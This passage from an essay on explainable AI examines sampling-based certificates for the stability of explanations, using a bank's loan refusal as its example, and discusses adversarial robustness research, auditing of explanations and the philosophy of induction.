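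Such an answer is harder to detect in longer forms. With n unlisted answers and a radius of r, it appears in roughly r/n of the additions of up to r answers. With 1,000 unlisted answers and a radius of 3, it would appear in about 0.3 percent of them.

The bank can find this flaw by restoring the unlisted answers one at a time, which takes only 100 runs. Checking every pair takes another 4,950, after which the bank needs random sampling only for larger combinations.

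The bank can also make the certificate cover other distributions by lowering ε. If a distribution makes each addition at most c times as likely as uniform sampling does, the label changes at most c times as often under it. For example, sampling uniformly from only the additions that include one particular answer makes each of them about 34 times as likely. To keep the failure rate at most 5 percent under this distribution, the bank needs ε = 0.0015, which takes 3,100 samples without a failure at δ = 0.01. The resulting certificate covers all 100 choices of the particular answer at once. Covering every choice of two particular answers would take about 155,000 samples, nearly as many as the 166,751 runs needed to check every addition and be certain.

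### Random changes and chosen ones

Image classifiers show a much larger gap between the two kinds of change. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first searched for a small change to each image that would alter its label. When the search succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes to that image, of up to five or ten times the size of the first change. The third and fourth columns give the share of these images for which at least one random change altered the label.

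| Test images | Fooled by a small chosen change | Random, up to 5 times as large | Random, up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes at a time (3,072 numbers per image) | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST, two classes at a time (784) | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs, two classes at a time (2,700) | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 (150,528) | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
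| ImageNet, VGG19 (150,528) | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

If an image keeps its label through 2,000 random changes of a given size, the tester can certify at δ = 0.01 that at least 99.77 percent of changes of that size preserve the label. About 96 percent of the ImageNet images would have received this certificate for VGG19, even though a change a tenth of the size could fool the network. The certificates would be sound, because the changes that fool the network make up a tiny share of all changes.

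A classifier can be more robust to random changes than to chosen ones because a chosen change points straight at the decision boundary, while a random one spreads its length over all d dimensions of the input. Only about 1/√d of the random change's length points in any given direction. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to chosen changes by a factor proportional to √d. For the ImageNet images, √d is 388.

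Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat boundary, the share of random changes that cross it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions d. In a ball around the image with a radius k times the distance to the boundary, the part beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball, whose radius is √(1 − 1/k²) times as large. That part therefore makes up at most ½(1 − 1/k²)<sup>d/2</sup> of the original ball's volume. For CIFAR-10 and k = 10, this bound is about one in ten million.

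If the boundaries were flat, 2,000 random changes would cause a misclassification for about one in 5,000 vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, but the observed share was 41 percent. Either real boundaries bend toward the images, or the search often missed the closest change and overestimated the distance. The formula therefore exaggerates how often random changes miss the weak points of small images, though the ImageNet results show that they often do miss those of large images.

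Random testing works when typical inputs lie very close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which random changes cross the boundary at a steady rate regardless of the number of dimensions. A designer would not want that classifier, because slight noise would disrupt it. The safety margin that protects ordinary inputs from noise also keeps random tests from finding a classifier's vulnerability to attack. On CIFAR-10, adding random noise to the training images left the networks about as easy to attack and made them much less accurate.

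These results are about slight changes to every pixel, whereas an addition restores a whole answer. At radius 3, the set of additions is small enough to search completely, so the search would find any addition that changes the decision. At larger radii, the two cases become more alike. If approval required five particular answers together, only about one in 300,000 of the additions of up to ten answers would include all five.

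### Whether rare exceptions matter

Marques-Silva argues for certainty because of the stakes. He holds that errors are unacceptable in safety-critical settings, such as those where lives are at risk, and warns that unsound explanations could have catastrophic consequences. His wider category of high-risk uses, which follows European Union documents, includes judgments of creditworthiness and so covers the bank's refusal.

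Hard stability, where no addition changes the label, guarantees a stability rate of 100 percent under every distribution over additions. If even one addition changes the label, the rate is zero under the distribution that always picks that addition. A bank that wants a guarantee for every distribution therefore has to prove hard stability.

Even then, someone has to choose the set of perturbations. Hard stability at radius 3 gives no guarantee about the effect of a fourth answer. A sufficient reason covers every combination of answers, including ones no applicant could give. Suppose the form asks about both home ownership and mortgages, and the model approves anyone who reports a mortgage but no home. An exact explanation of our applicant's refusal must then include one of those two answers just to exclude an impossible applicant. Marques-Silva reports research on explanations that respect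 constraints on which answers can occur together, but someone still has to specify those constraints.

The best argument for probabilistic guarantees is that a few rare perturbations can cause most of the drawbacks of guarding against all of them. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. They point out that researchers in control engineering and the analysis of algorithms have long assumed that a few rare events cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case design. In machine learning, those drawbacks include lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. When they measured how well classifiers withstood 99 percent of the points in small boxes around CIFAR-10 images, their method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points. They also prove that for some problems, learning to withstand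 most perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning, whereas learning to withstand all of them can take arbitrarily many.

Ruling out every exception makes explanations longer. In the loan example of Koriche and colleagues, two conditions with 2 percent exceptions could replace six with none. This is a strong argument for allowing some exceptions, since a list of conditions too long to understand explains nothing, even if it is rigorously proved.

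But "2 percent" is a share of applicants drawn from a distribution that, in their method, the user sets through σ. A larger σ keeps the random forms closer to the applicant's own. Suppose a list fails only when three particular unlisted answers all differ from hers. At σ = 0, where every form is equally likely, the list fails on 12.5 percent of matching forms. At σ = 3, where each answer keeps its value about 95 percent of the time, it fails on about 0.01 percent. The share of real applicants for whom it fails depends on how often those three answers occur together in the population, which neither figure measures.

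I think the usefulness of a small stated failure rate depends on whether anyone is looking for the exceptions. Sensor noise and the facts a reader happens to know don't tend to fall on a model's weak points, so the rate is informative if the distribution is roughly right. But a lawyer contesting the refusal will try the answers most likely to overturn it, and so will applicants who learn which answers help. For them, the bank should check all the small additions and make clear that it has only sampled the larger ones.

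### Who can check an explanation

The bank has its own reasons to prefer some explanations to others. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what outsiders can verify when the provider keeps its model secret. Its example is a company that screens job applications by machine and wants its decisions to look fair. Users or a regulator can pool the applicants' data, the decisions and the explanations, but can't run the model.

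They treat a local explanation as a region around an input and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. For our applicant, the region is everyone who gives the same 20 answers, and the rule is "refuse". The explanation's *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the model's decision differs from the rule. The auditor tries to estimate how many of the provider's explanations have a local loss above some limit, such as 5 percent.

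To check a local explanation, an auditor needs to see several people from the region it covers, which is unlikely when the region is small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With much less data, for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations on which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the auditor can't overcome this by combining weak evidence from many thinly populated regions. To show this, they construct two kinds of model that differ in how many of their explanations are bad but look exactly alike to anyone who sees only a few people per region.

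If the 20 answers were independent coin tosses, about one applicant in a million would match ours on all of them. Finding 90 such people, enough to support a 95 percent claim at δ = 0.01, would take about 94 million applicants. Real answers are correlated, so the number needed would be smaller, but few banks have nearly enough applicants.

Linear explanations can be even more local. In one example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the population on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any linear rule for a ball around a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of that ball or covers at most 3<sup>1−d</sup> of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

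They conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in such cases, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could. An auditor who can run the model on any form needs only ninety additions, drawn with the auditor's own random numbers, to check one list, and can also search for additions that fail. A certificate that the bank issues for itself is weaker evidence, because the bank could have chosen a distribution that rarely restores home ownership.

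Local loss is measured on real people, so nobody has to invent a distribution, but the auditor needs data on an enormous number of them. Random additions take almost no effort to generate, but they may not resemble anything that happens to real people.

An explanation can also pass either check and still be dishonest, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress about their own check. Many different lists may be sufficient for the same refusal, so a bank could pick the one that mentions income and leave out the one that mentions the applicant's neighborhood.

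### What a robust explanation has to be robust to

The sampling test checks whether the model's label stays the same when the listed answers are combined with additional ones, but not whether a different method or a slightly different applicant would produce the same list. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) defines the robustness of an explanation by whether it stays the same under these changes of method and input.

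Their first criterion, *explanatory robustness*, requires several methods with the same goal to give matching explanations for the same prediction and different explanations for clearly different predictions. The second, *explanation method robustness*, comes first in their procedure and requires each method to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Agreement between methods means little if each would give the same explanation whatever the model did.

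Popular methods have failed on each count. Schuster and Boge cite one comparison in which several saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, looked strikingly similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights. In another, adding a constant to every input changed the maps even though the predictions stayed identical. Studies have also found that LIME and SHAP rarely agree.

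A stability certificate can't reveal such failures. Suppose a method lists the first 20 questions on the form for every applicant. If the bank's model refuses nearly any form that is mostly blank, these lists will be very stable for refused applicants, even though they don't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant or distinguish one case from another.

Schuster and Boge regard their criteria as necessary for trust but not sufficient, because the correct explanation is usually not known independently, and methods can agree on a wrong one. They leave it to later experiments to determine how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with an explanation being correct.

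Schuster and Boge's definitions also require choices like the tester's. Someone has to decide how similar two applicants must be before their explanations should match. Since different cases may occasionally deserve the same explanation, they offer a weaker version that limits only the probability that different cases share one. That probability again depends on how often each pair of cases comes up.

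### The same assumption in the problem of induction

Philosophers have looked to PAC learning for an answer to the problem of induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, Gilbert Harman introduced PAC learning's standard of success to philosophers in lectures that he and Sanjeev Kulkarni developed into the book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007).

*Special Issue III* (2009) of the philosophy journal *Abstracta* contains Harman and Kulkarni's summary of their book and several replies. Some philosophers hold that we justify our methods of inference by adjusting them and our beliefs until they fit together. Harman and Kulkarni object that the results are fragile and unreliable. They would rather justify a method by how likely it is to reach correct conclusions, which the theory of VC dimension calculates. In the simplest case, they too assume that the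 same distribution produces the data and the new cases.

In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), Valiant states two conditions for induction. The first, which he calls the invariance assumption, is that the setting in which a learner applies a generalization does not differ fundamentally from the one in which the learner formed it. The second is that the world contains a regularity of a kind the learner can learn.

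By the no-free-lunch theorem, no program learns every target, which is why the second condition is necessary. Learning theory can still prove good things about a general method such as empirical risk minimization, and Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald explain how in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) summarizes their answer, the general method takes two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and learning theory can show that it does well relative to whatever class the user supplies. Once the user has fixed the class, the method becomes a procedure that takes only data, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that procedure. Learning theory can therefore justify the method only relative to a class.

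The sampling test also takes two inputs, an explanation and a distribution over perturbations. The theorems justify the test relative to any distribution the tester supplies, but they give no reason to prefer one distribution to another, just as learning theory doesn't identify which class contains a good rule for the bank's loans.

In his reply to Harman and Kulkarni, the statistician Glenn Shafer doubts that the same-distribution assumption often holds. He recalls a 1703 letter in which Jacob Bernoulli told Leibniz that anyone who saw the young outlive the old 1,000 times and the reverse 500 times could conclude that the first was twice as probable. Leibniz replied that the future need not follow the past, because "new diseases attack mankind." Shafer adds that tests generally show that order matters in the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods, so researchers shuffle the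 data first. Shuffling makes the training and test portions resemble each other, but it doesn't make next year's loan applications resemble this year's.

People can also change the distribution by acting on a prediction. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in a review of *Reliable Reasoning*, mention a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule may be accurate, but it would fail after a government laundry program, because washing clothes doesn't prevent lung cancer. Similarly, if the bank tells refused applicants that a savings account would have helped, many will open one, and having an account will then predict repayment less well.

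A further objection is that the guarantee applies to the method that produces explanations, rather than to any particular explanation. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, describes a traveler about to board an aircraft. A theorist who justifies only methods can't assure the traveler that the current theory of aerodynamics is true, only that scientists reached it by a method that will eventually lead to the truth. The applicant is in a similar position, because the chance that her certified explanation is bad can be much higher than δ, as the case of the 1,000 applicants showed.

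### Whether explanations make the assumption easier to defend

Within the test, the assumption is much easier to defend for explanations than for learning, because the bank generates its own additions. The test is also more like a survey of a finite population than a prediction about the future. As long as the model stays the same, its labels on the 166,751 additions are fixed, and a sceptic could check them all. The bank also doesn't need a second condition like Valiant's, because it isn't looking for a regularity.

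The difficulty in using the result is that no real process produces the additions. Past and future loan applicants come from the same sort of process, and the bank can look for evidence that this process has changed, for example by comparing this year's forms with last year's. But nobody applies for a loan with 97 of the 120 answers blank, and the applicant knows all her own answers. The certificate's 5 percent therefore doesn't correspond to any real-world frequency, and no observation could show that drawing additions uniformly was the right choice.

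The choice of perturbations doesn't limit every guarantee equally. Blohm and colleagues sample the kind of inputs that the classifier will meet, so the only doubts are the usual ones about whether the sample matches those inputs. For counterfactuals under retraining, the perturbations also correspond to a real process, but a bank would have to retrain many times on fresh data to sample it directly.

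The bank could base the distribution of additions on real data by recording which facts people raise when they dispute a refusal. If it ran the model on 90 such additions and the label never changed, it could claim, at δ = 0.01, that at most 5 percent of future objections of the same kind would change it. That claim would be meaningful to applicants, but it would depend on future objections resembling past ones. This assumption would be fragile because people who dispute refusals learn from one another. If a lawyer discovered that mentioning home ownership turns the refusal into an approval, they would tell other lawyers, and soon most objections would mention it.
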